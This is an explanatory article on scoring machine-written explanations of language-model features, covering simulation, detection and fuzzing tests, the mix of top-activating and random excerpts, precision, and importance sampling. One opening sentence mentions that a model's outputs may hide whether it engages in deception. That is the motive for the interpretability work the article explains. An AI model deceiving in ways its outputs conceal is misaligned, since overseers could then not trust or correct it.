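# Top-Activating and Random Excerpts in Tests of Feature Explanations

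## How an explanation of a feature is written and scored

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in ordinary words what the internal parts of another language model respond to. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes many thousands of unlabeled intermediate numbers for each token. Researchers want labels for these numbers because a model's outputs may not show how it arrived at them. For example, OpenAI, which published the first large set of machine-written labels in May 2023, said that outputs alone might not reveal whether a model relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception.

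A capable model can write an explanation of a feature in a few seconds, but checking whether the explanation is good is harder. The usual method is a prediction test, in which a model reads the explanation and some text excerpts, then predicts where in the excerpts the feature activates. Researchers mostly use the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly and excerpts picked at random, and the mix of the two affects the explanation's score.

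### Neurons, features and activations

Individual neurons, the units of a network that each output one number per token, are hard to label because many of them respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. They think one likely cause is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

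A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the model's internal state at one token, a list of numbers $x$, and re-expresses it through a much longer list of features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compute the value of feature $i$ and then rebuild the state from all the features together:

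$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The SAE learns the weights $w_i$, the offsets $b_i$ and $b$, and a direction $d_i$ for each feature. Training reduces both the error between $x$ and the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ and a penalty that grows with the total size of the feature values. The penalty discourages using many features on the same token, so nearly all of the values are exactly zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, get the same result more directly by keeping the few largest values on each token and setting the rest to zero.

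A feature's activation is its value on a given token. The feature fires on a token when its activation there is above zero, and is silent otherwise. The tests treat neurons and SAE units alike, so "feature" can mean either one, and a neuron's output can serve as its activation.

SAE features are inactive on almost all tokens. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, with about 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of 131,000 features, fewer than 60 of which fire on a token, so the average feature fires on at most about one token in 2,200. The typical feature fires less often than that. In their sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times, or at most once in 50,000 tokens, and 15% never fired.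 They report that less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts activate a given feature, though an appendix gives a looser figure of under 0.1% of the dataset for most features.

### From a corpus to a sentence

Suppose an SAE has a feature that fires only on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". This feature is hypothetical, but it is based on a real neuron. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's labels, credits co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the machine-written explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, used the version with "don't" and "won't" in a July 2024 post to illustrate how labels go wrong.

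The stop feature starts without a label, identified only by its position in a very long list. Paulo and colleagues first run 10 million tokens of varied text through the model and the SAE, 256 tokens at a time, and store the activations. That sample makes about 312,500 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Suppose the stop feature fires in 250 of them, or 0.08%.

The second step is to pick 40 of those 250 excerpts, mark the tokens on which the feature fires, list the activation values underneath, and give the result to the explainer, the model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an openly available model, with a prompt that asks for a short description of what the marked examples have in common. The explainer has no access to the internals of the model under study. It might write a precise label, such as "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", or one that is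 too broad, such as "the word 'stop'".

In the third step, a scorer receives the sentence and a fresh set of excerpts without their activations, and predicts where the feature fires. The scorer can be the same model as the explainer or a different one. The sentence is its only information about the feature, so any success beyond guessing should come from the sentence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, and the scorer's predictions make that hypothesis testable.

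### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, asks for the most. The scorer predicts an activation for every token. Given the excerpt "Please don't stop the music", a scorer with the correct label should predict zero on every token except "stop". The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}$ and the true ones $a$, taken over the tokens of all the excerpts pooled together, as Chen (2026) sets out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*:

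$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar{a})(\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to them. Scores can also be negative. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves $r$ unchanged, so the units do not matter. Adding a second excerpt, "The bus will stop here", on which the feature is inactive, brings the total to ten tokens if "don't" counts as one. The correct label still scores 1 over the ten tokens. The label "the word 'stop'" leads the scorer to predict equal activity on both occurrences of the word, and the score falls to 0.67.

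Bills and colleagues considered another test better than correlation, according to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). That test puts the predicted activations into the model in place of the real ones and measures how much the model's output changes. It took too much computation to use widely, and they found that correlation was a reasonable substitute.

In detection, the scorer reads an unmarked excerpt and answers yes or no to whether the feature fires anywhere in it, instead of making a prediction for each token. For the stop feature, "We won't stop until the work is done" should get a yes and "The bus will stop here" a no. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer five shuffled excerpts at a time and collect its answers as a list of ones and zeros. A score of 1 means that every answer was right, 0.5 is the score expected from guessing, and a score well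 below 0.5 means that the label misleads the scorer. The median detection score was 0.51 when they paired features with random labels, compared with 0.74 for the labels that the explainer had written for those features.

Fuzzing tests whether a label picks out the right words, while detection tests whether it picks out the right kind of passage. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label. With the marked token in bold, "They don't **stop** for lunch" is a correct item for the stop feature and "They don't stop for **lunch**" is an incorrect one. Fuzzing uses the same scale as detection, and its median scores were similar, at 0.51 for random labels and 0.76 for real ones.

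Detection and fuzzing exist largely because simulation takes many more tokens. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring one feature on 100 excerpts takes about 17,000 input tokens by detection, 19,600 by fuzzing and 104,900 by the more efficient of two simulation methods. That method also needs the scorer's token probabilities, which the companies behind the leading closed models did not provide.

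### Recall, precision and balanced accuracy

Yes-or-no answers allow a label to be tested as a classifier, with recall and precision measuring different kinds of mistakes. Recall is the share of the feature's activating excerpts that the label picks out. Precision is the share of the label's picks on which the feature fires.

Suppose a test set has 100 excerpts on which the stop feature fires, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and 100 on which it does not fire, 10 of which contain "stop" in some other use. Suppose also that the scorer applies each label without error. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It matches all 100 firing excerpts and 10 of the others, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 100/110, or 0.91. The label "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It matches 60 of the firing excerpts and none of the others, so its precision is 1 and its recall is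 0.6.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rate on firing excerpts and the success rate on silent ones. The broad label, which is wrong only on the ten stray uses of "stop", scores (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, and the narrow label scores (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is simpler than balanced accuracy, but on an unbalanced test set it rewards a scorer for always giving the more common answer. EleutherAI's detection test used 50 firing excerpts and 20 silent ones, so a scorer that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of SAEs, has the opposite imbalance. Its test set holds 4 excerpts chosen for their activation and 10 random ones, so if the feature is silent on all the random ones, a scorer that always answered no would also be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy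 gives both scorers 0.5. EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy for this reason, whereas *SAEBench* reports accuracy.

### Two separate choices of excerpts

Testing an explanation takes two sets of excerpts, one for the explainer and one for the scorer. A poor first set can make the label too narrow, and a poor second set can hide that error. If all 40 of the explainer's excerpts contain "don't stop", the explainer has no evidence that the feature also activates on "won't", and it will probably write the narrow label. If the scorer's excerpts also contain only "don't stop", that label will get a perfect score.

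Published pipelines differ in whether they use separate text for writing and scoring explanations, and whether they use different models for the two steps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a recent example of a more careful pipeline. It draws the two sets of excerpts from separate articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each set, so that a label cannot score well by repeating a phrase from the passages it was based on. It also has two models write labels and test each other's.

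| Pipeline | Excerpts for the explainer | Excerpts for the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | The 20 top-activating texts out of 50,000 | Top-activating and random texts |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Top-activating texts, plus others drawn with a probability proportional to their activation | 2 top-activating, 2 drawn in proportion to activation, 10 random |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens | 100 activating (10 from each tenth of the activation range), 100 non-activating |
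| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 10 top-activating, plus 5 from each quarter of the activation range | Up to 50 activating from across the quarters and 50 random silent ones; also up to 50 silent ones on which a similar feature fires |

### What researchers do with the scores

Scores were first used to sort labels that no human had time to read. OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and most of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that it accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. SAEs have since increased the number of features to label, while newer tests have made scoring cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about 1,300 dollars with an open model, against roughly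 200,000 dollars with earlier methods. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, now hosts many such labels and stores scoring runs. Paulo and colleagues add that a low score can indicate that a feature has no simple description, and that researchers can use scores to tune the explainer.

Researchers also use scores to compare SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs on several measures, including their test, which they ran on 1,000 features at a time. They concede that this kind of score has not reliably distinguished one SAE design from another, so small differences deserve some caution.

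Other researchers use scores to decide which features to study. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares features that reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random state with features that do not. The stable features had clearly higher detection scores. The paper then compares the labels of only the features that scored above 0.7. Among these, the word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Such a cut-off is sensible, but it makes the finding depend on the test set, because with a different draw of excerpts, a somewhat different group of features would pass.

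## Why both kinds of excerpt are needed, and what each hides

### OpenAI's protocol of 2023

Bills and colleagues introduced the mixed test set together with simulation. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It then acted as the scorer, predicting a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token of ten 64-token excerpts, five top-activating and five random. Bills and colleagues also used a "random-only" score, based on five random excerpts alone, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes.

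The random-only score is easier to interpret. Random excerpts resemble the model's training text, so the score estimates how well an explanation works on ordinary text. Bills and colleagues nevertheless saw a problem with small random samples, and *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) repeats their reasoning. Five random excerpts may contain no token on which the neuron is strongly active, and then the test cannot show that an explanation misses the neuron's main behaviour. They may also contain no token on which the scorer predicts strong activity, and then the test cannot show that the explanation is too broad. Adding top-activating excerpts fixes only the first problem. The top-and-random score therefore falls more when predictions are too low than when they are too high, and it tends to let overly broad explanations pass.

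According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues' other reason for reporting top-and-random scores was that a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no short explanation that covers all of them. They wanted to know whether their method would work if that problem went away. This is a sensible way to test a method, but it is a weaker basis for trusting one particular label, because the neuron's other behaviours may hardly appear among its five strongest excerpts.

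*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) still gives a low average score of 0.15 over all the neurons, with lower scores in later layers. In layer 10, neurons averaged 0.147 on the top-and-random score. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. They wrote an explanation for a combination, adjusted the combination to fit the activations that the explanation predicted, and repeated both steps. The resulting combinations averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of single neurons, so the method can produce high scores when a short sentence fits. However, the search optimized the score directly, so any tolerance the score has for broad explanations also affected which combinations the search found.

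*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability* reports both scores for GPT-2 models and for CRATE, a model design intended to give neurons more consistent meanings. With twelve layers, the two designs scored about the same on top-and-random excerpts, where GPT-2 averaged 0.063 and CRATE 0.068. On random excerpts alone, CRATE averaged 0.051, almost twice GPT-2's 0.027. The paper's explanation is that GPT-2's neurons also fire on irrelevant text, which only random excerpts can reveal. All four averages are close to zero, though, and come from small explainer and scorer models, so the comparison is better evidence that the choice of excerpts matters than that CRATE is twice as interpretable.

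### Tests made of one kind of excerpt

If a yes-or-no detection test contains only top-activating excerpts, a scorer that always answers yes gets every item right. Always answering yes is an explanation-free rule, meaning one that answers test items without reading the explanation or the text. If the corpus is in English, the useless label "English text" also gets a perfect score, because a scorer that follows it answers yes every time. The test measures only recall, because it contains no item on which a broad label could be wrong.

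Now suppose the test contains only random excerpts, and the feature fires in 1 excerpt in 10,000. A scorer that always answers no is right 99.99% of the time, and so is a scorer that follows almost any label for something rare. The label "recipes for pickled walnuts" would score almost perfectly as a description of the stop feature, because nearly every excerpt contains no such recipe and doesn't activate the feature.

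Such a test with 100 random excerpts has a 99% chance of containing none on which the feature fires. The same problem arises under OpenAI's settings if the test is of an SAE feature instead of a neuron. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens make 320 tokens. An average feature in the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied fires on about one token in 2,200, so it has at most a 14% chance of firing in those excerpts. If it doesn't fire, its true activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined.

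Researchers search the stored activations for excerpts that activate the feature, which takes very little computation, and add them to the test directly. Drawing more random text would also work in principle, but it takes about 30,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including one that activates the feature, and about 100,000 to expect ten. Paulo and colleagues' cost estimate for detection implies 170 input tokens per excerpt, so 100,000 excerpts would take 17 million tokens for one feature, and more than two trillion for an SAE with 131,000 features.

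The effect of mixing follows from a short formula. Let $s$ be the share of test items on which the feature fires, $R$ the recall, and $F$ the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of silent excerpts that the scorer wrongly accepts. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = sR + (1-s)(1-F)$$

A scorer that always answers yes has $R = F = 1$ and accuracy $s$. A scorer that always answers no has $R = F = 0$ and accuracy $1-s$. With equal numbers of firing and silent excerpts, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and both scorers get 0.5. A scorer that answers yes at random with a fixed probability also gets 0.5, because it too has $R = F$.

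A lopsided test set is still less informative than an even one when scored with balanced accuracy. If a set has only ten silent excerpts, one wrong answer on them changes the score by 0.05, compared with 0.005 if it has a hundred.

### Counterexamples that a random draw misses

The mixed set keeps the crudest labels from passing, but a badly wrong label can still pass. If the word "stop" occurs in 1 excerpt in 1,000 and the stop feature fires in 1 in 10,000, the label "the word 'stop'" matches ten excerpts for every one on which the feature fires, so its precision in ordinary text is 10%.

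Random excerpts will seldom expose this, because the broad label goes wrong only on silent excerpts that contain "stop" in some other use, which are about 0.09% of all silent excerpts. A test with 100 random silent excerpts has about a 9% chance of including at least one. Otherwise, a scorer that applies the broad label faithfully gets the same perfect score as one that has the correct label. The table gives the chance for the numbers of random or silent excerpts that published pipelines use, assuming their excerpts contain "stop" equally often.

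| Pipeline | Random or silent excerpts in the test | Chance of at least one stray "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | 5 | 0.4% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 10 | 0.9% |
| EleutherAI | 20 | 1.8% |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | 50 | 4.4% |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 8.6% |

The fourth of these pipelines adds silent excerpts on which a similar feature fires, which should raise the chance of including a stray "stop". A test that relied on random draws alone would need about 3,300 silent excerpts for a 95% chance of including one. Even then, one false alarm among 100 silent excerpts lowers balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.995, which is easy to miss in a list of thousands of features.

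EleutherAI wrote in 2024 that its own detection and fuzzing tests, like simulation, are biased toward recall, and that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision. It expected the problem to grow with the size of SAEs, because larger ones have rarer and more specific features. For example, if the feature fires in 1 excerpt in 100,000 and "stop" is as common as before, the broad label's precision drops from 10% to 1%, but the chance that 100 random excerpts will show the label is too broad hardly changes.

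Some evidence suggests that real explanations have this fault. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons as a claim that the neuron activates on all strings that refer to a certain concept, and on no others. Explanations that had scored at least 0.8 under OpenAI's method reached a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the strings where the explanations predicted activity. They also fired on many strings that the explanations did not cover, so breadth was not the only fault. OpenAI had claimed only that such scores covered a neuron's top-activating behaviour.

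EleutherAI's generation scoring works in the opposite direction. A language model reads only the label and writes ten new passages that should activate the feature, and the researchers count how many do. A label that is too broad should score badly, since a model that knows only "the word 'stop'" will often write "the bus stop". EleutherAI tested 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, and for a significant fraction of them the passages did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggests that the labels may have left out necessary context, but allows that the model may have written poor passages. Generation scoring can also miss labels that are too narrow. Given "'stop' after 'don't'", the model writes only "don't stop" and every passage activates the feature, so the test does not show that the feature also activates on "won't stop".

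Other remedies change the excerpts. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples to an explanation, then revise the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. EleutherAI proposed choosing non-activating excerpts from those that activate similar features, instead of at random.

### Precision in ordinary text

The stray "stop" is a mistake in the label. A scorer can also raise false alarms on text that has nothing to do with the label, and for a rare feature a small rate of these is enough to ruin precision. If the feature fires in a share $\pi$ of ordinary excerpts, then

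$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi)}$$

A label with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a balanced accuracy of (0.95 + 0.99)/2 = 0.97. In a test set with equal numbers of firing and silent excerpts, the share of firing excerpts, $\pi$, is 0.5 and the label's precision is 0.99. In ordinary text, $\pi$ is 0.0001, so a million excerpts contain 100 on which the feature fires. The label flags 95 of these, along with 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 excerpts. Its precision is therefore 95/10,094, or slightly under 1%.

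Both precisions are correct. They use the same label and scorer, but the first applies to the test set and the second to ordinary text. Readers go wrong when they take the first as the precision on ordinary text.

A scorer that makes no false alarms on 100 random silent excerpts might still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%, because a scorer with that rate would make none about one time in twenty. Since this feature's frequency is only 1 in 10,000, a label with a perfect score on 100 firing and 100 silent excerpts could have a precision of about 0.3% in ordinary text. For a precision of even one half, the false-alarm rate must be about as low as the feature's frequency, and a test with only 100 silent excerpts cannot confirm a rate that low.

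How much this matters depends on what the label is for. If a researcher sees the feature fire on a passage and looks up what it means, the label "the word 'stop'" will always be true of that passage, though less informative than the correct label. High recall is enough for this use. Predicting whether the feature is active requires precision, because a researcher who uses this label to predict activity whenever "stop" appears will be wrong nine times out of ten. Telling features apart requires precision too, because the researcher may confuse this feature with one that fires on every "stop".

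Low precision in ordinary text can come from the scorer rather than the label. If a scorer wrongly matches one unrelated excerpt in a hundred, even the correct label for a rare feature will appear to have a precision of about 1%, and the test will mostly be measuring the scorer's errors. This is a fair argument for balanced accuracy, which falls only slightly when the scorer makes a few such mistakes. However, it also falls only slightly when the label causes them.

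### Weighting excerpts by their true frequency

Statisticians have a standard way to oversample some items and still estimate what would happen in ordinary text. The tester draws each item $x$ with whatever probability $q(x)$ is convenient, and then counts it with a weight equal to its true frequency $p(x)$ divided by $q(x)$. For any quantity $g$, such as 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise,

$$\sum_x p(x)\,g(x) \;=\; \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,g(x) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,g(x_i)$$

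Items that the tester oversampled count for less and items that the tester undersampled count for more. The method is called importance sampling.

A test of the stop feature might use 100 firing and 100 silent excerpts. Firing excerpts make up 0.0001 of ordinary text but half of the test, so each needs a weight of 0.0002 for the test to match ordinary text. Silent excerpts make up 0.9999 of ordinary text and the other half of the test, so each needs a weight of about 2, as much as 9,999 firing excerpts combined.

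With these weights, the estimated precision depends almost entirely on whether the silent excerpts include a false alarm. The broad label matches all 100 firing excerpts, which together weigh 0.02. If no silent excerpt contains a stray "stop", the estimate is 100%. If one does, it adds a weight of 2, and the estimate falls to 0.02/2.02, or about 1%. The true precision is 10%. About 91% of tests would give an estimate of 100% and the rest would give 1% or lower, so no test of this size would give an estimate close to 10%. Averaged over many draws, the estimated false-alarm rate is the correct 0.09%. Reweighting therefore removes the bias from oversampling, but 100 random silent excerpts are still too few to estimate precision reliably.

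A tester can get a better estimate by also sampling the silent excerpts unequally. Suppose that 50 of the 100 contain "stop" without activating the feature, and the other 50 come from the rest of the silent text. The scorer with the broad label gives a false alarm on each of the first 50. Such excerpts make up 0.0009 of ordinary text, so together the 50 contribute 0.0009 to the share of text the scorer flags, and the firing excerpts contribute 0.0001. The estimated precision is 0.0001/0.001, or exactly 10%, on every draw.

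Targeted sampling only works if someone can guess in advance where the label will go wrong. A word search is enough to find candidates for the label "the word 'stop'", but a label such as "sarcastic praise" needs a model to find them. The scorer must also be very reliable. One mistake on the 50 unrelated excerpts adds about 0.02 to the total and lowers the estimate from 10% to under 0.5%. Better sampling deals with errors in the label, but leaves the scorer's own errors as the main problem.

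### A crowd study with weighted sampling

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems with human raters in *Beyond Top Activations*. They studied neurons in image-recognition networks, so the excerpts were images, but the sampling problem is the same. Crowd workers saw an explanation and 15 images at a time and selected the images that showed the concept it named. The paper criticises earlier crowd studies for showing raters only the highest-activating images. Its authors wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over the whole dataset. Having people label 50,000 images for one neuron and its explanation costs about 600 dollars, and doing this for a few thousand neurons would cost about a million.

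A uniform sample of images would be cheaper, but it is unlikely to include enough examples of a rare concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore draw each image in proportion to the size of its contribution to the correlation. For image $x_i$, neuron $k$ and concept $t$, the ideal sampling probability is

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_{ki}\,\bar{c}_{ti}|$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the normalised activation and $\bar{c}$ the normalised presence of the concept. Nobody knows the second factor before the raters have done their work. The study fills it in with a guess from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. It then mixes this distribution with the uniform one:

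$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection, which is necessary for the weighted estimate to be unbiased. It also ensures that $q(x)$ is at least a fifth of $p(x)$, so no image has a weight above 5. Without that limit, one image that SigLIP had wrongly scored very low could dominate the estimate.

The other half of the method accounts for errors by the raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. At that rate, a majority vote of three raters would still mark a concept as present in 13% of the images that lack it. For a rare concept, false positives would far outnumber true positives. The study instead computes the probability that the concept is present from the ratings, the known error rate and a prior probability. With a prior of 0.05, three yes votes out of three give a probability of 0.66, and two out of three give 0.15,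 though a majority vote would count both as a yes. Another version uses SigLIP's estimate as the prior.

Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the sampling cuts the number of images by a factor of about 13 and the treatment of ratings cuts the number of raters per image by a factor of about 3, which together reduce the cost by a factor of about 40. They checked the combination against the image dataset's existing labels on 10 neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. In the main study, three raters judged each of 180 images per neuron, for 100 neurons in each of two networks and five methods of writing explanations. The resulting 1,000 pairs of neuron and explanation cost $2.16 each, for a total of $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000.

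The average correlations were low, around 0.2 at best. The best method was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. Two methods that use language models to write explanations did no better than simpler ones. The authors attribute this partly to those methods' focus on highly activating images, which made their explanations too specific. Language-model tests with random negatives have the opposite weakness of accepting explanations that are too broad. The crowd study differs because it measured how explanations perform across the dataset, including the many images with middling activations that a top-activating set leaves out.

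Guided sampling helps more when SigLIP detects the concept well. When SigLIP did little better than chance, the average error was 0.268 with guided sampling and 0.271 with uniform sampling. For concepts it detected almost perfectly, the errors were 0.089 and 0.677, respectively. The choice of prior also affects the scores. For the best method on one of the two networks, the average correlation was 0.10 with a fixed prior and 0.25 with SigLIP's. That method ranked first with either prior, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

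### Variance reduction or classification

Language-model pipelines could weight their excerpts in the same way, but the top-and-random sets in common use are unweighted. Paulo and colleagues explain why researchers accept the resulting bias. Scoring hundreds of excerpts per feature by simulation takes a lot of computation, so the test has to be small. A small sample gives a steadier score when it includes plenty of activity than when the feature is mostly inactive. On this view, oversampling the strongest excerpts reduces variance without requiring a larger test. The score is useful for comparing explanations, as long as nobody reads it as performance on ordinary text.

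Paulo and colleagues themselves prefer to judge an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. They argue that SAE features are silent so often that whether a feature fires matters more than how strongly. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a feature fires on a small share of tokens, and its nonzero activations have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. A predictor that gives $m$ whenever the feature fires and 0 otherwise captures approximately

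$$\frac{1}{1 + (s/m)^2}$$

of the variance in the activations. If $s$ is half of $m$, that is 80%, so a yes-or-no answer does capture most of what simulation asks for. If $s$ equals $m$, it captures only half. For a feature whose strength varies widely, and whose weak and strong activations mean different things, the classifier view discards something that matters.

They also object that simulation concentrates on activating excerpts, which make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts, when identifying the silent ones seems relatively more important. This is a strong objection, but it also applies to their own test, which uses 100 firing and 100 silent excerpts. That oversamples the firing ones by a factor of at least 5,000, and the test does not reweight the results to correct for this. Its balanced accuracy measures how often the scorer is right on each group, so a label with 10% precision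 can still get a perfect score. The two sides therefore differ less in how they treat base rates than in which firing excerpts they choose and whether the scorer gives each excerpt a number or a yes-or-no answer. Treating a label as a classifier gives researchers a reason to care about precision, but they still need a test that can measure it.

The classifier view does allow cheaper tests. Detection takes about a sixth as many tokens as the more efficient simulation method, so a tester could use about six times as many excerpts for the same money. Going from 100 random silent excerpts to 600 would raise the chance of catching the broad "stop" label from 9% to 42%, but the test would still miss the label more often than not.

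The two approaches also rank features somewhat differently in practice. EleutherAI compared simulation scores with the average of its detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations and found a correlation of 0.61. It treated this as a sanity check because it did not regard simulation as the ground truth. At that correlation, one score leaves more than 60% of the variation in the other unexplained, so some explanations that pass one kind of test would probably fail the other.

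## What the mixture does to a correlation score

Simulation scoring, as Bills and colleagues designed it, pools the tokens of all ten excerpts and computes one correlation. Averaging a separate correlation for each excerpt would give a different number. Researchers still pool tokens. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several language-model agents to explain neurons, also pools the activations from all its held-out inputs before computing the correlation.

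A scorer can raise its pooled correlation by picking out the excerpts on which the feature is active, and by picking out the right tokens inside them. When the test set is made of top-activating and random excerpts, the first skill alone can raise the correlation a lot.

### When the correlation has no value

The correlation formula divides by the spread of the true activations and by the spread of the predictions. If the activations are all the same, or the predictions are, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

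When a feature doesn't activate on any of the random excerpts, its true activations are constant, and the predictions can be constant too. A scorer that accurately applies the correct label for the stop feature to five random excerpts will almost always predict zero on all 320 tokens.

In practice, a language model's predictions are seldom exactly constant. Simulation usually averages the possible activation values, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so the predictions might vary between 0.01 and 0.02. Correlation ignores scale, so this variation counts as much as variation between 1 and 2, and the score depends on meaningless fluctuations.

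Adding top-activating excerpts fixes both problems. The true activations now include some large values, and any reasonable label leads the scorer to predict activity somewhere. However, the top-activating and random excerpts now also differ greatly in activation.

### Credit for finding the right excerpt

Suppose a test has two excerpts of four tokens each. The feature's activations are 4, 6, 4, 6 on the first and 0, 0, 0, 0 on the second. The table gives the pooled correlation for four sets of predictions.

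| Prediction on the first excerpt | Prediction on the second excerpt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 4, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.96 |
| 6, 4, 6, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.85 |
| 4, 6, 4, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.27 |

The second row scores 0.96 although its predictions contain no information about which tokens matter. The third row's predictions rank the tokens in reverse order and still score 0.85. The last row's predictions are right for every token of the first excerpt but miss that the feature is silent on the second, so they score only 0.27.

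These numbers are extreme because the feature is active on every token of the first excerpt, at nearly the same strength. Many SAE features don't behave this way. In 2023, researchers found a feature in a small model that fired on currency symbols. On a passage listing prices in pounds, euros and dollars, its activations were 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€", 4.9 on "$" and zero on the other eleven tokens. If that passage is paired with one of the same length where the feature is inactive, a scorer that only recognises the price list, predicting one value on all its tokens and zero elsewhere, scores 0.34.

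GPT-4's label for this feature was "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data". A scorer that took this label literally would score 0.55 on the price list alone, while one given the label "currency symbols" would score 0.98. For this feature, finding the right tokens affects the score far more than finding the right passage.

### Splitting the score in two

Chen separates the two skills with an identity that restates known results from statistics. Let $a_{st}$ be the true activation on token $t$ of excerpt $s$, and $\hat{a}_{st}$ the predicted one. Excerpt $s$ has a mean activation $\bar{a}_s$, and the mean over all tokens is $\bar{a}$. Let $T$ be the sum of $(a_{st} - \bar{a})^2$ over all tokens, which measures the total variation, and let $W$ be the sum of $(a_{st} - \bar{a}_s)^2$, which measures the variation inside excerpts. The quantity

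$$\eta = \sqrt{1 - \frac{W}{T}}$$

measures how much of the variation in the true activations comes from differences between excerpts. Its square is the share of the variance that would remain if every token took its excerpt's mean. The same quantity for the predictions is $\hat{\eta}$. The pooled correlation is then

$$r = r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta} \;+\; r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}$$

Here $r_w$ is the within-excerpt correlation. It is the correlation between activations and predictions over all tokens, after each excerpt's mean activation is subtracted from its activations and its mean prediction from its predictions. The between-excerpt correlation $r_b$ is the correlation between the excerpts' mean activations and mean predictions, weighted by excerpt length.

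The split is exact because deviations from an excerpt's own mean sum to zero within that excerpt. They still sum to zero when multiplied by anything constant across the excerpt, so the cross terms vanish, leaving one within-excerpt part and one between-excerpt part. In the two-excerpt example, $\eta^2$ is 50/54. The predictions with the tokens backwards have $r_w = -1$, $r_b = 1$ and the same $\eta$ as the truth, so their score is 50/54 − 4/54, or 0.85.

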